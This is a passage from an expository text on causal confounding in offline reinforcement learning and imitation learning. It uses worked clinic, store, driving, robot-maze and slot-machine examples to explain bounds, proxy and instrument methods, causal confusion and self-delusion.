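An algorithm that fits these terms to the log uses P(u | s, a) in place of P(u | s) in both lines. This is the same error as in the clinic example, but here it also affects the prediction of the next state, and therefore the estimated value of everything that follows.

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified example of a store. Each day the stock is full or empty, the manager buys goods or does not, and the profit is 1 or 0. A hidden condition is present on nine days out of ten. On those days, buying is profitable when the stock is full, and not buying is profitable when it is empty. On the other days, the reverse is true. This rule is unrealistic, but it keeps the arithmetic short. Independent price changes flip the profit on one day in ten.

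The manager reacts to the hidden condition in exactly the wrong way, so he makes a profit only when prices reverse the result, for an average of 0.1 a day. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. A policy that always buys when the stock is full and never when it is empty would make the right choice on nine days out of ten. Its average daily profit would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and its discounted total 8.2.

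The average recorded profit is 0.1 for every combination of stock and purchase, so the log gives no reason to prefer this policy. Forecasts of the next state based on the log are also wrong. In the log, a day with empty stock and no purchase is followed by full stock 10 percent of the time. If someone imposed "no purchase" on days with empty stock, the figure would be 82 percent. A learner that assumed the logged averages were the effects of the purchase decisions would estimate the value of every policy as 1.

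Bareinboim and colleagues prove that logs of this kind alone can never determine the effects of actions. For any such process, there is another with the same logged rewards and transitions but different action effects. For example, the same log could come from a second store where the recorded frequencies are the true effects of buying and no policy is worth more than 1. The log also has the Markov property, so once the current state and action are known, earlier history does not help predict what comes next. Checking for that property therefore cannot detect this confounding.

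### Hidden conditions that last

The store's hidden condition changes at random every day. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) defines a confounded Markov decision process in the same way, with a hidden variable that takes a new random value at each step and affects the recorded action, the reward and the next state. For a new policy that uses only the state, this is an ordinary decision problem. Each action in each state has one correct average reward and one correct set of transition probabilities, although the log may give wrong estimates of them.

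*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) also considers a hidden context that lasts for a whole episode, as a patient's underlying condition might. This case is harder because the meaning of a recorded state then depends on the policy that led to it.

Suppose that patients in the clinic who do not recover on the first day return on the second. If their severity were redrawn overnight, treating them all would cure 70 percent on the second day, just as on the first. If severity lasts, most of those who return are severe cases. If everyone was treated on the first day, 83 percent of those who return are severe (0.25 out of 0.30), and treatment on the second day cures 57 percent. If no one was treated, 78 percent are severe and treatment would cure 59 percent. If the doctor's rule was followed, 73 percent are severe and treatment would cure 61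 percent.

"Still ill on day two" thus has no fixed value, and even perfect estimates from one policy's patients would be somewhat wrong for another's. But when a hidden condition lasts, the patient's history provides evidence about it. A patient who failed to respond to treatment is more likely to be a severe case, and a policy based on the whole history, rather than only today's state, can use this information.

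### How the error grows with the number of decisions

With a hidden variable that is redrawn at each step, errors add up at a limited rate. Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1, the learned model misjudges each average reward by at most ε_R, and it puts at most a share ε_P of the probability on the wrong next states. Probability misplaced at step t of an H-step task can cost no more than the H − t rewards still to come. The total error is therefore at most

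H ε_R + ε_P H(H − 1)/2

If both errors are 0.02, this limit is 1.1 out of a possible 10 for a ten-step task. For a hundred-step task it is 101, which is more than the total reward available, so it guarantees nothing.

A lasting hidden variable can turn a slight bias in each decision into a large one. Suppose a different doctor decides each day for ten days whether to treat a patient, and treats severe cases with probability 0.55 and mild ones with probability 0.45. Recovery is measured at the end, and treatment on all ten days or on none leads to the same recovery rates as treatment or no treatment, respectively, in the table above.

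After one decision, the odds that a treated patient is severe are 0.55 to 0.45, or about 1.22 to 1. Each further day of treatment multiplies the odds by 1.22. Among patients treated on all ten days, the odds are 7.4 to 1, so 88 percent are severe, and their recovery rate in the log is 0.55. Among patients never treated, 88 percent are mild, and the rate is 0.74. With a single decision and everything else unchanged, the logged rates would have been 0.68 with treatment and 0.575 without. These are close to the true rates of 0.70 and 0.55, and in the right order.

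Weighting does not help, because the weights contain the same error. To evaluate a policy over T decisions, the usual method multiplies the return of each logged episode by a product of ratios, one for each decision:

Π_t π(a_t | h_t) / b(a_t | h_t)

Here h_t is the recorded history and b is the behaviour policy estimated from the records. The method requires every decision to be unconfounded given that history, a condition epidemiologists call sequential ignorability. Namkoong and colleagues show that when this condition fails at every decision, even weak confounding can produce a bias that grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

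### What a confounded log still proves

A log cannot identify the effect of treatment without assumptions about severity, but it does rule some values out. Bareinboim and colleagues use limits that Charles Manski and James Robins derived around 1990. They require only that the outcome lies between 0 and 1. The patients who received action a show how a works for them. For everyone else, the outcome under a could have been anything from 0 to 1:

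P(a) E[Y | a] ≤ E[Y | do(a)] ≤ P(a) E[Y | a] + 1 − P(a)

The clinic treated half of its patients, and 54 percent of those treated recovered. If none of the other patients would have recovered under treatment, the overall recovery rate under treatment would be 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.27. If all of them would have, it would be 0.77. Of the untreated patients, 75 percent recovered, so the overall rate without treatment must lie between 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 and 0.875. The true rates, 0.70 with treatment and 0.55 without, fall within their respective intervals.

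The intervals overlap, as they must in any log, so an analyst can never rank two actions from these limits alone. Ranking them would require the better action's lower limit to exceed the worse action's upper limit. But the better action's lower limit is at most the share of cases that received it, and the worse action's upper limit is at least the share of cases that did not receive the worse action. The second share is at least as large as the first because it includes every case that received the better action.

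Longer sequences widen the limits further because fewer logged episodes match the policy being evaluated. In the ten-day example, only about 0.14 percent of patients receive treatment every day, so the limits on the value of always treating cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

### Limiting the strength of the confounder

An analyst can narrow the interval by assuming a limit on how much hidden information affected decisions. Namkoong and colleagues extend Paul Rosenbaum's model, which limits how far the odds of treatment can differ between two people with identical records. If the limit is Γ = 2, one person's odds can be at most twice the other's. Γ = 1 means there is no hidden confounding.

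For a yes-or-no outcome and a single decision, the calculation is short. Half of the patients in the clinic received treatment and 54 percent of them recovered. Let q be the unknown rate at which the other half would have recovered with treatment. Then

E[Y | do(treat)] = 0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × q

Rosenbaum's assumption implies that the odds q/(1 − q) lie within a factor Γ of the treated patients' odds, 0.54/0.46. The same steps give an interval for no treatment.

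| Limit on odds ratio, Γ | Recovery if all treated | Recovery if none treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.455 to 0.621 | 0.675 to 0.804 |
| 3 | 0.411 to 0.659 | 0.625 to 0.825 |
| 6 | 0.352 to 0.708 | 0.542 to 0.849 |
| No limit | 0.270 to 0.770 | 0.375 to 0.875 |

The intervals begin to overlap at a Γ of about 2.6. Below that, the analysis supports withholding treatment, which is the wrong decision, and an analyst who thought Γ = 2 was generous would have reported it as robust. The doctor's odds of treating are 9 to 1 for severe cases and 1 to 9 for mild ones, a ratio of 81. The method measures how much hidden influence a conclusion can withstand, but someone who knows the clinic has to judge how much hidden influence there is.

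In a sequence of decisions, the assumption has to cover each one. If the limit is Γ at every decision, the weight for an episode of T decisions can be wrong by a factor of up to Γ^T. A modest Γ of 1.5 allows a factor of about 58 over ten decisions. Namkoong and colleagues therefore derive their useful bounds for a case in which hidden information affects only one decision, so the factor stays at Γ however long the episode is.

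Their main example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They compare two automated policies that differ only in whether the patient receives antibiotics on arrival. An undiagnosed condition such as heart failure can delay the sepsis diagnosis, and therefore the antibiotics, while also making death more likely. They assume that after this first decision the care team follows standard protocols based on recorded vital signs and laboratory results. In simulations of sepsis care and of interventions for autistic children, their bounds stayed informative when they allowed for meaningful amounts of confounding, whereas a simpler bound became nearly useless with even a negligible amount.

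The assumption that only one decision is confounded is convenient, and it rests here partly on a conversation with an emergency physician. Unrecorded judgement surely also plays some part later in a hospital stay. For instance, a move to comfort care on the fifth day would violate the assumption.

*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) allows hidden variables to affect every decision, but assumes that their values at each decision are independent of their values at any other. This rules out the steady build-up in the ten-day example. The assumption seems reasonable for daily fluctuations in demand, but not for a patient's underlying illness.

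### Proxies for the hidden variable

Hidden variables do not always bias estimates made from logged decisions. If a patient's smoking is unrecorded and influences the doctor's choice, but affects recovery only through the patient's recorded oxygen level, adjusting for that level removes the bias. Bareinboim and colleagues give a sequential version of the back-door criterion that covers such cases. In their two-decision example, hidden variables influence both actions, but ordinary weighting and step-by-step averaging both recover a policy's true value of 0.9.

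When severity affects recovery directly, the analyst needs some other recorded variable. Suppose the clinic records the result of a blood test that is positive in 80 percent of severe cases and 20 percent of mild ones. Adjusting for the test as if it were severity barely helps. The estimates become 0.57 with treatment and 0.72 without, still in the wrong order.

A second indicator of severity makes it possible to fully determine the treatment's effect. Suppose the records also show who came by ambulance, which is more common in severe cases. Among patients of equal severity, the test result must be unrelated to treatment and to how the patient arrived. Among patients of equal severity who receive the same treatment, coming by ambulance must also be unrelated to recovery.

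The idea is to find a score for each test result, h(+) and h(−), whose average among severe cases equals their recovery rate under treatment, and likewise among mild cases. Nobody can check this directly, since severity is hidden. But a score that is right for both groups is also right for any mixture of them, and the log contains two different mixtures. Of the treated patients who came by ambulance, 77 percent test positive and 52 percent recover. Of the other treated patients, 68 percent test positive and 58 percent recover. The scores must therefore satisfy

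0.77 h(+) + 0.23 h(−) = 0.52

0.68 h(+) + 0.32 h(−) = 0.58

The solution is h(+) = 0.367 and h(−) = 1.033. (A score above 1 is no cause for concern, because h is a calculating device and not a probability.) The final step is to average the scores over all patients, treated or not, half of whom test positive:

E[Y | do(treat)] = 0.5 × 0.367 + 0.5 × 1.033 = 0.70

This is the true value. The same steps give 0.55 for untreated patients. The analyst does not need to know how common severe cases are or how accurate the blood test is.

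The method requires the two mixtures to differ. If ambulance patients had the same share of severe cases as the others, the two equations would be identical and h would have no unique solution. When the mixtures differ only slightly, small errors have a large effect on the answer. Here, recording a recovery rate of 0.60 instead of 0.58 in the second group would move the final answer from 0.70 to 0.76. A hidden variable with more than two levels needs proxies with at least as many levels. For continuous variables, the pair of equations becomes an integral equation, whose solution Liao and colleagues call a bridge function.

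Venkatesh and Malikopoulos use proxies in the Bellman equation. They correct the reward term using recorded states, actions and rewards, provided that the relevant matrices are invertible, which is the general form of the condition that the mixtures differ. But for next states, they keep the transition frequencies in the log, which are averaged over the hidden contexts in which the original decision-maker acted. A planner using their model could therefore estimate each action's reward correctly and still get the probabilities of the next states wrong. In the store example, it would predict full stock 10 percent of the time when the correct figure is 82 percent.

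### Mediators and instruments

The effect of treatment is also recoverable if the log contains the mechanism through which it works. Suppose treatment helps only by raising the level of a drug in the blood. The level is adequate in 75 percent of treated patients and in 25 percent of the others, who get the drug elsewhere, and it does not depend on severity. Bareinboim and colleagues show how an agent can use Pearl's front-door formula in such a case, with w as the drug level:

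E[Y | do(a)] = Σ_w P(w | a) Σ_a' E[Y | w, a'] P(a')

The inner sum estimates the effect of the drug level, using treatment status a' to adjust for severity. With an adequate level, the recovery rates consistent with the clinic's figures are 0.635 among the treated and 0.915 among the untreated, which average 0.775. With an inadequate level, they are 0.255 and 0.695, which average 0.475. The outer sum then gives 0.75 × 0.775 + 0.25 × 0.475 = 0.70 for treatment and 0.25 × 0.775 + 0.75 × 0.475 = 0.55 for no treatment. Both results are correct, although the calculation uses no data on severity. It would fail if treatment also helped in a way other than through the drug level, for example because treated patients got more attention from nurses.

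An instrument is a variable that changes the action but is unrelated to the hidden confounder and affects the outcome only through the action. Suppose the drug is in short supply on a random half of days. On those days the doctor treats 85 percent of severe cases and 5 percent of mild ones. On normal days the figures are 95 and 15 percent. Severity is equally common on both kinds of day, so any difference in recovery must come from treatment. The shortage lowers the share of patients treated from 0.55 to 0.45, and the recovery rate from 0.6525 to 0.6375. Dividing one difference by the other gives the effect of treatment:

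0.015 / 0.10 = 0.15

This matches the true difference between 0.70 and 0.55, but only because the shortage affected severe and mild cases equally. If it had changed treatment only for mild cases, the ratio would have been 0.10, the effect for those patients alone. The method also needs a lot of data. With 1,000 patients, the standard error of the 0.015 difference would be about 0.03, twice the difference.

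A hospital may not have a valid instrument or a good pair of proxies in any one dataset, so Liao and colleagues combine several sources, such as data from different hospitals or regions, each of which may supply a different part of what the analyst needs. They handle single decisions in some generality, but their algorithm for sequences assumes that states follow Gaussian dynamics and that linear functions are adequate. For linear models of single decisions, they prove that the shortfall of the learned policy shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records. This guarantee depends on the causal assumptions, which cannot be confirmed by collecting more records.

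### Using a confounded log to guide experiments

An agent that can choose its own actions does not need any of these assumptions, because its choices do not depend on the hidden variable. A small trial can also reveal that a log is confounded. If the clinic treated 100 patients chosen at random, about 70 would recover, which is more than three standard errors above the 54 predicted from the log.

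Mixing the log with new trials, however, can be worse than discarding the log. Bareinboim and colleagues tested this with the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), which at each round chooses the action with the highest optimistic estimate, meaning its average reward so far plus a margin that shrinks as trials accumulate. They used their own earlier example rather than the clinic with hidden severity. In their example, physicians choose treatments by a patient's age, which the agent cannot see, and treatment 0 cures 40 percent of patients while treatment 1 cures 30 percent. One version of the algorithm started with no data, and another treated 5,000 logged cases as its own trials.

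The version without the log soon found the better treatment. The version with the log favoured the worse one and had not fully corrected this by the end of 10,000 rounds. About 1,000 logged patients had received treatment 0 and none had recovered, so UCB's formula gives treatment 0 an optimistic estimate of only about 0.14 even at round 10,000. The estimate for treatment 1 never falls much below its true rate of 0.30, so the algorithm rarely tries treatment 0, the better treatment.

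Bareinboim and colleagues propose using the log only to compute the assumption-free limits described above. Their version of the algorithm, UCB+, ignores the logged averages but keeps each action's optimistic estimate within its limits. The limits alone cannot rank the actions, but they can when combined with a few trials. If the upper limit for the worse action is below the better action's true value, the algorithm can drop the worse action almost at once.

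The upper limit equals 1 minus the share of all cases that received the action and failed. Those cases would have failed under that action whoever chose it. The log is therefore most useful when decision-makers often took a bad action and it often failed.

In the simulations, the benefit depended on the gap between the treatments' recovery rates. With rates of 0.40 and 0.10, the upper limit for the worse treatment was 0.30, and UCB+ settled on the better one almost immediately. For this case, the theory guarantees that the expected number of recoveries lost by choosing the worse treatment stays below about 1.3, however long the trial lasts. The corresponding bound for ordinary UCB is about 247 after 10,000 rounds. With rates of 0.40 and 0.30, the upper limit was 0.50, and UCB+ performed the same as UCB. The clinic with hidden severity resembles this second case, because the upper limit for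 no treatment, 0.875, is higher than the treatment's cure rate of 0.70.

Juliani and colleagues extend the idea to sequences of decisions. They assume that chance redraws the hidden variable at each step and that no reward exceeds some maximum b. Their causal Bellman equation gives an upper limit V̄(s) on what any policy can earn from state s:

V̄(s) = max_a { P(a | s) [R̃(s, a) + γ Ẽ V̄(s')] + (1 − P(a | s)) [b + γ max_s' V̄(s')] }

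R̃ is the average logged reward, and Ẽ is the average over logged next states. The equation uses these averages when the log contains the action, and otherwise uses the best possible reward and next state.

In the store example, the manager made the generally profitable choice on only 10 percent of days, so the equation allows that choice's daily profit to be as high as 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.91. This limits the discounted total to 9.1, which lies between the true best value of 8.2 and the absolute maximum of 10. The opposite choice, which the manager made on 90 percent of days, could earn at most 0.19 a day. The better choice has the higher limit here because the log contains so little evidence about it, so a high limit is a reason to try an action but doesn't show that the action works.

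The agent then learns online, with γV̄(s') − V̄(s) added to its reward at each step. This encourages it to move towards states with high limits. Over an episode the added terms cancel except for the starting state's limit, so they cannot change which policy is best, although a poor limit can slow learning. In the store the limit is 9.1 whether the stock is full or empty, so it would give the agent no guidance.

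The equation is impractical for robots, whose positions and movements are continuous, so Juliani and colleagues approximate it with neural networks. They replace the maximum over actions with an average over logged actions, assuming that the original controller was competent. They also look for the best next state only among nearby states. The proof that V̄ is an upper limit does not cover these changes, so the evidence for the practical method is experimental.

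One of their tests uses Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose state consists of 11 numbers. The controller that produced the log could see all of them, but the learning agent could not see the angle of the thigh joint. Without that angle, a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, performed less than half as well as it did with the full state. Across simulated walking and hand-control tasks, agents with the modified reward consistently outperformed both agents without it and agents whose extra rewards came from either of two methods that ignore confounding.

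Part of Hopper's loss is unrelated to confounding, since an agent that cannot sense its thigh would move badly even after learning from perfect data. The hidden angle also changes smoothly over time, whereas the theory assumes it is drawn independently at each step. The gains on this robot therefore suggest that the method can be useful outside the conditions for which Juliani and colleagues proved it works.

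## Imitating an expert, and treating one's own actions as evidence

An agent that learns from a doctor's records can copy the doctor instead of estimating how well each treatment works. Imitation learning trains a policy on an expert's recorded behaviour, usually in tasks such as driving, where people can demonstrate good performance more easily than they can define a reward for it. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, estimates how often the expert took each action in each recorded state and then acts with the same frequencies.

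Copying an expert can fail when the expert saw something that affects the outcome and that the imitator cannot see. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of learning to drive from drone footage of a highway. The car ahead brakes half the time. The driver behind watches its tail light and accelerates only when the light is off, which is always the right choice and earns a reward of α. The footage does not show tail lights, so an imitator can learn only that the driver accelerates half the time. A clone that accelerates at random half the time is right half the time and earns 0.5α.

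The clinic with hidden severity shows a milder loss. The doctor treats half of all patients and 64.5 percent recover. A clone that treats a random half would cure 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 62.5 percent. With two actions, the loss is a covariance:

expert's average − clone's average = E[A τ] − E[A] E[τ]

A is 1 when the expert takes the first action and 0 otherwise, and τ is the amount by which that action improves the outcome in a given case. The clone treats as many patients as the doctor but no longer matches treatment to patient. In the clinic, treatment adds 0.2 to a severe case's chance of recovery and 0.1 to a mild one's, so the loss is 0.095 − 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.02. On the highway, accelerating improves the outcome by α when the road is clear and worsens it by α when it is not, so the loss is 0.5α.

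A clone can also beat its expert if the expert used the hidden information in a harmful way. The store manager who reacted to a hidden condition in exactly the wrong way made a profit of 0.1 a day. A clone that bought goods as often as he did at each stock level, but at random, would average 0.24 a day.

A clone has the same expected reward as the expert, under any reward function, if its inputs include everything the expert's choices depended on. This is because the weight π(a | s)/b(a | s) from off-policy evaluation is then 1 for every recorded decision.

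### Causal confusion

An imitator can also have too much information. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine named this problem "causal confusion" in 2019. In their best-known example, a car's camera films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can predict the driver's braking almost perfectly from the light, without learning to detect pedestrians. But when the network drives, the light comes on only after it has braked, so nothing triggers it to start braking. Covering the dashboard during training would force the network to learn from the road.

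*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two related failures. In the inertia problem, a driving policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the copycat problem, a policy that receives its own history learns to repeat its last action. *Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (Swamy, 2022) calls this the latching effect and mentions cars that begin to turn and then keep turning in circles.

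A constructed example shows why such a policy looks good before deployment. Suppose a traffic signal changes with probability 0.05 at each time step, and the expert always goes on green and stops on red. The rule "repeat the last action" predicts the expert's action correctly 95 percent of the time. But a car that follows this rule never responds to the signal. Even if its first action is right, the probability that its action matches the signal falls to 67 percent after ten steps and eventually approaches 50 percent.

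### Confounding or feedback

In 2021, Jonathan Spencer and colleagues argued that these failures were due to covariate shift, a change in the distribution of a policy's inputs, rather than causal confusion. Feedback produces the shift, because a policy's actions affect its later inputs. The previous action was always the expert's in the demonstrations, but it is the policy's own when the policy drives.

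The right account depends on whether the imitator can see the signal. If it can, there is no hidden common cause. The expert's next action depends only on the signal, so a correct fit to the demonstrations would ignore the last action. A network that copies the last action has learned a shortcut that fails in only one frame in twenty, but feedback turns this small error into a large one. The brake-light example is the same kind of case if the camera shows the road well enough.

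If the imitator cannot see the signal, the signal is a hidden common cause of the expert's last action and next action. The correct prediction is then that the expert will repeat its last action with probability 0.95. But the imitator chose its own last action without seeing the signal, so that action contains no information about it, and the probability that the expert would now take the same action is only 0.5. Even a perfect fit to unlimited demonstrations therefore gives the wrong answer. Covariate shift still occurs, but confounding explains why a better fit cannot correct the error.

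Swamy connects the two accounts. Suppose the imitator's sensors miss a stop sign. It could eventually infer the sign from other cars slowing down, but early in the episode it has too little information to act well. Its first mistakes create a history unlike any expert's, and a policy trained only on expert histories then treats those mistakes as an expert's choices. In simulated control tasks, giving such a policy access to the history could make it perform worse. The remedy is on-policy training, which runs the imitator in its environment and compares whole trajectories with the expert's. Swamy reports a proof that, under certain identifiability conditions, on-policy training is necessary and sufficient for successful imitation. This training requires an environment or simulator in which the imitator can safely make mistakes.

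Hidden noise calls for a different remedy. Suppose persistent wind pushes a quadcopter off course despite its pilot's efforts to fly straight. The wind affects successive recorded actions and, through the earlier ones, the recorded position, so a clone learns to swerve. An imitator should infer a hidden stop sign, but it should not reproduce a gust. Swamy uses the previous state s_{t−1} as an instrument, since it helps predict the current state but comes before the gust. The learned policy f has to satisfy

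E[a_t | s_{t−1}] = E[f(s_t) | s_{t−1}]

This works only if the disturbance is short. A wind that was already blowing at the previous step would also have affected the instrument. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) treats both problems together by dividing the hidden variables into a part the expert can observe and a part that is only noise. The imitator uses its history to infer the first part, and the estimation method filters out the second.

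The dispute over names was still unsettled in 2026. Guo and colleagues write that the only general fix so far is to ask an expert for corrections while the policy runs, which is expensive. They add that each of the other fixes addresses one failure, and nobody has shown that any of them works on another.

Their own case involves a small network that corrects a large robot model. When a human operator takes over, the network learns the difference between the operator's action and the action the large model proposed. If the network also receives that proposal as an input, it can cancel the proposal by subtracting it. Guo and colleagues prove that its task then becomes identical to cloning the operator's whole action, which a small network with a few examples cannot do well. Their full method, which omits that input, raised success at inserting a plug into a socket from 10.0 to 53.3 percent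 after two hours of human data. They call the problem causal confusion, but their proof involves no hidden variable, so the problem is more like the case of the visible traffic signal than that of the hidden one.

### Choosing what an imitator should use

When some causes are hidden, a causal graph can show which recorded variables an imitator should use and which it should ignore. The sequential π-backdoor criterion, which Kumor and colleagues published in 2021, assigns each action a set of variables that the imitator can observe by then. The criterion looks at each action on the assumption that the imitator, using its assigned variables, will choose all later ones. For every action, at least one of these conditions must hold:

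- the action no longer affects the outcome
- the assigned variables block every back-door path between the action and the outcome.

Bareinboim and colleagues show that if the criterion holds, an imitator that copies the expert's action frequencies given these variables will match the expert's expected reward. This result holds in every model that fits the graph and does not require knowing the reward function. The criterion is also necessary when the imitator may use everything that precedes each action. If no choice of variables satisfies it, then for any imitator there is a model with the same graph in which the imitator's expected reward is lower than the expert's.

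The first condition allows an imitator to get an early action wrong if a later one makes up for it. Suppose a doctor chooses a starting dose for reasons the records omit, but only the final dose affects recovery. If the imitator can set the final dose correctly without relying on the starting dose, its errors in the starting dose don't affect recovery.

The second condition is strict because the imitator's own inputs have to block the paths. An analyst who evaluates a policy can adjust for variables that the policy does not use, but an imitator has no such separate step. An analyst can therefore calculate the value of some policies from the log even though copying the expert with the same inputs would fail.

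Bareinboim and colleagues tested the criterion on four small graphs, with 10,000 randomly generated models for each. On the three graphs where imitation was possible, clones that followed the criterion had an average performance gap of 0.04 or 0.05 percent. The gap was as high as 0.26 percent for clones that used every available variable and 0.27 percent for clones that used only the expert's recorded inputs. The criterion worked, but even the larger gaps are small, which suggests that the wrong inputs often reduce performance only slightly in a randomly chosen model. The highway example, where the clone loses half of the reward, is close to a worst case.

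### A compass in the wind

Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, applied the criterion to much longer tasks. In one of them, a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", has to walk through a maze within 1,000 steps. The expert can observe which way the robot is facing. The imitator cannot, but it has a compass, whose reading depends on both the robot's orientation and a hidden wind. The wind also makes the goal easier or harder to reach. The compass affects nothing, so it is a collider on this path:

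success ← wind → compass ← orientation → movement

The path stays closed unless the imitator uses the compass. An imitator that does may learn, for example, to turn right whenever the compass points east, because both happened during eastward gusts in the demonstrations. When the wind changes, this rule sends the robot into walls. The criterion excludes the compass and keeps the robot's position, joint angles and velocities.

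The exact method is impractical over 1,000 steps because the list of relevant past variables keeps growing. Tagor and colleagues assume that influences, including hidden ones, reach back at most k steps and that the causal structure is the same at every step. They solve the problem for a short window and slide it along the task. They prove that the result still satisfies the criterion under these assumptions. In the large ant maze, windows of 1 to 10 steps worked best, and most algorithms did much worse with no history or with 100 steps.

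They compared ordinary and causal versions of behavioural cloning, GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn. GAIL rewards the imitator for behaviour that a second network cannot distinguish from the expert's. SQIL gives a reward of 1 for each of the expert's steps and 0 for each of the imitator's, then applies reinforcement learning. IQ-Learn estimates action values consistent with the expert's choices. A second set of tasks used a humanoid robot, hidden earth tremors and a misleading vibration sensor. The table gives success rates in percent, with the ordinary version before each arrow and the causal version after it.

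| | Ant, medium maze | Ant, large maze | Humanoid, medium maze | Humanoid, large maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 87.6 | 55.9 | 33.8 | 7.0 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.0 → 77.9 | 0.0 → 39.8 | 5.4 → 10.4 | 5.0 → 8.0 |
| GAIL | 0.0 → 74.1 | 0.0 → 7.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| SQIL | 0.0 → 90.7 | 0.0 → 45.0 | 0.1 → 24.7 | 0.0 → 8.0 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.0 → 84.3 | 0.0 → 58.9 | 2.4 → 19.1 | 0.0 → 3.0 |

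The ordinary versions never reached the goal in either ant maze. The causal versions did, but in longer tasks choosing the right inputs was not enough. In the large maze, small errors took the causal clone off the expert's route, and it could not recover. In the large humanoid maze even the expert usually failed, and the difference between 5 and 8 percent for cloning is within the margin of error.

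These results have several limits. The ordinary algorithms did about as well as the causal ones, and sometimes better, when the wind followed the same distribution as in the demonstrations, because the compass helped them predict the expert. They failed only when that distribution changed, which a test under the original conditions would not have revealed. The experiment thus measures robustness to a change in the hidden variable. The causal versions also received a short history, which the ordinary ones apparently did not, so the compass may not explain the whole difference in performance. The ant maze does not fully meet the conditions for matching the expert because the robot's orientation is hidden, so the evidence that causal imitation works there is only experimental.

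The method also needs a known causal graph. In a simulator, the designers can supply one. On a real robot, somebody has to know that the wind affects the task and the compass reading doesn't.

### A bookshelf with two backgrounds

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) dealt with a misleading correlation without using a graph, in an experiment on a real robot arm. Agia trained a policy to take a book from a shelf. The demonstrators pulled the target book out vertically if another book lay on top of it, and horizontally otherwise. Both motions were equally common, but each occurred more often with a particular background colour. With a white background, which usually went with horizontal pulling, the policy often pulled horizontally even when a book lay on top, and that book fell. The policy succeeded in 44 percent of trials.

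Agia then used a method called CUPID to decide which demonstrations to keep. It estimates how the policy's expected return would change if one demonstration counted slightly more in training. To do this, it runs the trained policy, calculates how much each demonstration influenced the actions taken, and weights that influence by how well the run turned out. CUPID identified horizontal pulls in front of a white background as harmful. After it rebalanced the data, a new policy trained on that data succeeded in 84 percent of trials.

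A competing method trained a classifier to separate states in failed runs from states in successful ones. The classifier seems to have made the same kind of mistake as the policy, attributing the failures to the stacked book, which was present when the robot failed, rather than to the background that led the robot to choose the wrong motion.

Each success rate comes from 25 trials, so the improvement of 40 percentage points has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. All the trials used a white background. The robot's camera could see the stacked book, so nothing important was hidden from the robot. With enough varied demonstrations, a correctly fitted model would have ignored the background. Rebalancing helps with a shortcut like this one, but it would not help the highway clone, because the tail light does not appear in any of the drone footage.

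### The prize and the frog

A model can predict an expert perfectly and still draw false conclusions when it acts in the expert's place. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call this self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). In their example, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that include the expert's choices and their results, but not what the expert knew.

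Let θ be the box with the prize, and a the box that someone opens. If the expert opens box 1, the prize must be there:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1

The model correctly predicts that the expert will find the prize:

P(prize | a) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1

Now the model has to choose. It has no information about θ, so it picks a box at random, as the expert's overall frequencies suggest. If it then treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it becomes certain of winning, whichever box it picked. Treating the choice as an intervention gives the right answer, because a random guess is not evidence about θ:

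P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1/2

Ortega and colleagues call θ a confounder but say that self-delusion is unrelated to the usual problem of confounding in observed data. The difference is probably when the error occurs. The model's predictions about the expert are correct, and they go wrong only when its own actions replace the expert's.

Getting this right requires knowing the causal order as well as the probabilities. If somebody placed the prize in whichever box the player chose, the records would look the same, but the choice really would guarantee the prize.

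### Learning from outcomes only

The error grows when choices repeat. Ortega and colleagues simulated an expert playing five slot machines. The best machine pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. The expert plays the best one 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. An imitator knows all these figures but not which machine is best.

Suppose the imitator tries machine 3 and loses. A loss is three times as likely if another machine is best, so the probability that machine 3 is best should fall from 0.20 to 0.08. But an imitator that also counts its own choice as evidence will reason that an expert is six times as likely to play machine 3 if that machine is best. Together, the two factors multiply the odds by 6 × 1/3 = 2, so the probability rises to 0.33 after a loss. The imitator is then more likely to play machine 3 again, and it will count that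 choice as further evidence.

Imitators that counted their own choices as evidence settled on the wrong machine in two of three 20-round runs. Those that treated their choices as interventions played the best machine in 14 of their last 15 rounds. Three runs only illustrate the pattern, but the arithmetic explains it.

The correct imitator uses Thompson sampling. It draws a value of θ according to its current probabilities, acts as the expert would if that value were true, and updates the probabilities from the outcome alone. William Thompson proposed this method in 1933, and many programs use it as a rule of thumb for balancing experiments against choosing the best option known so far. Ortega and colleagues derive it from the requirement that an agent treat its own actions as interventions. Under broad conditions, the imitator's policy converges to the expert's.

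One's own inclinations are sometimes evidence about which action is better. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a casino with two machines, where the same hidden conditions affect both the payouts and which machine a gambler feels like playing. Gamblers who follow their first impulse win 15 percent of the time, but they would win 45 percent of the time on the other machine. If they chose at random, they would win 30 percent of the time. An agent that notes its impulse before acting can learn to do the opposite. The model in the prize example has no such advantage, because its guess comes from a random number generator that θ does not affect.

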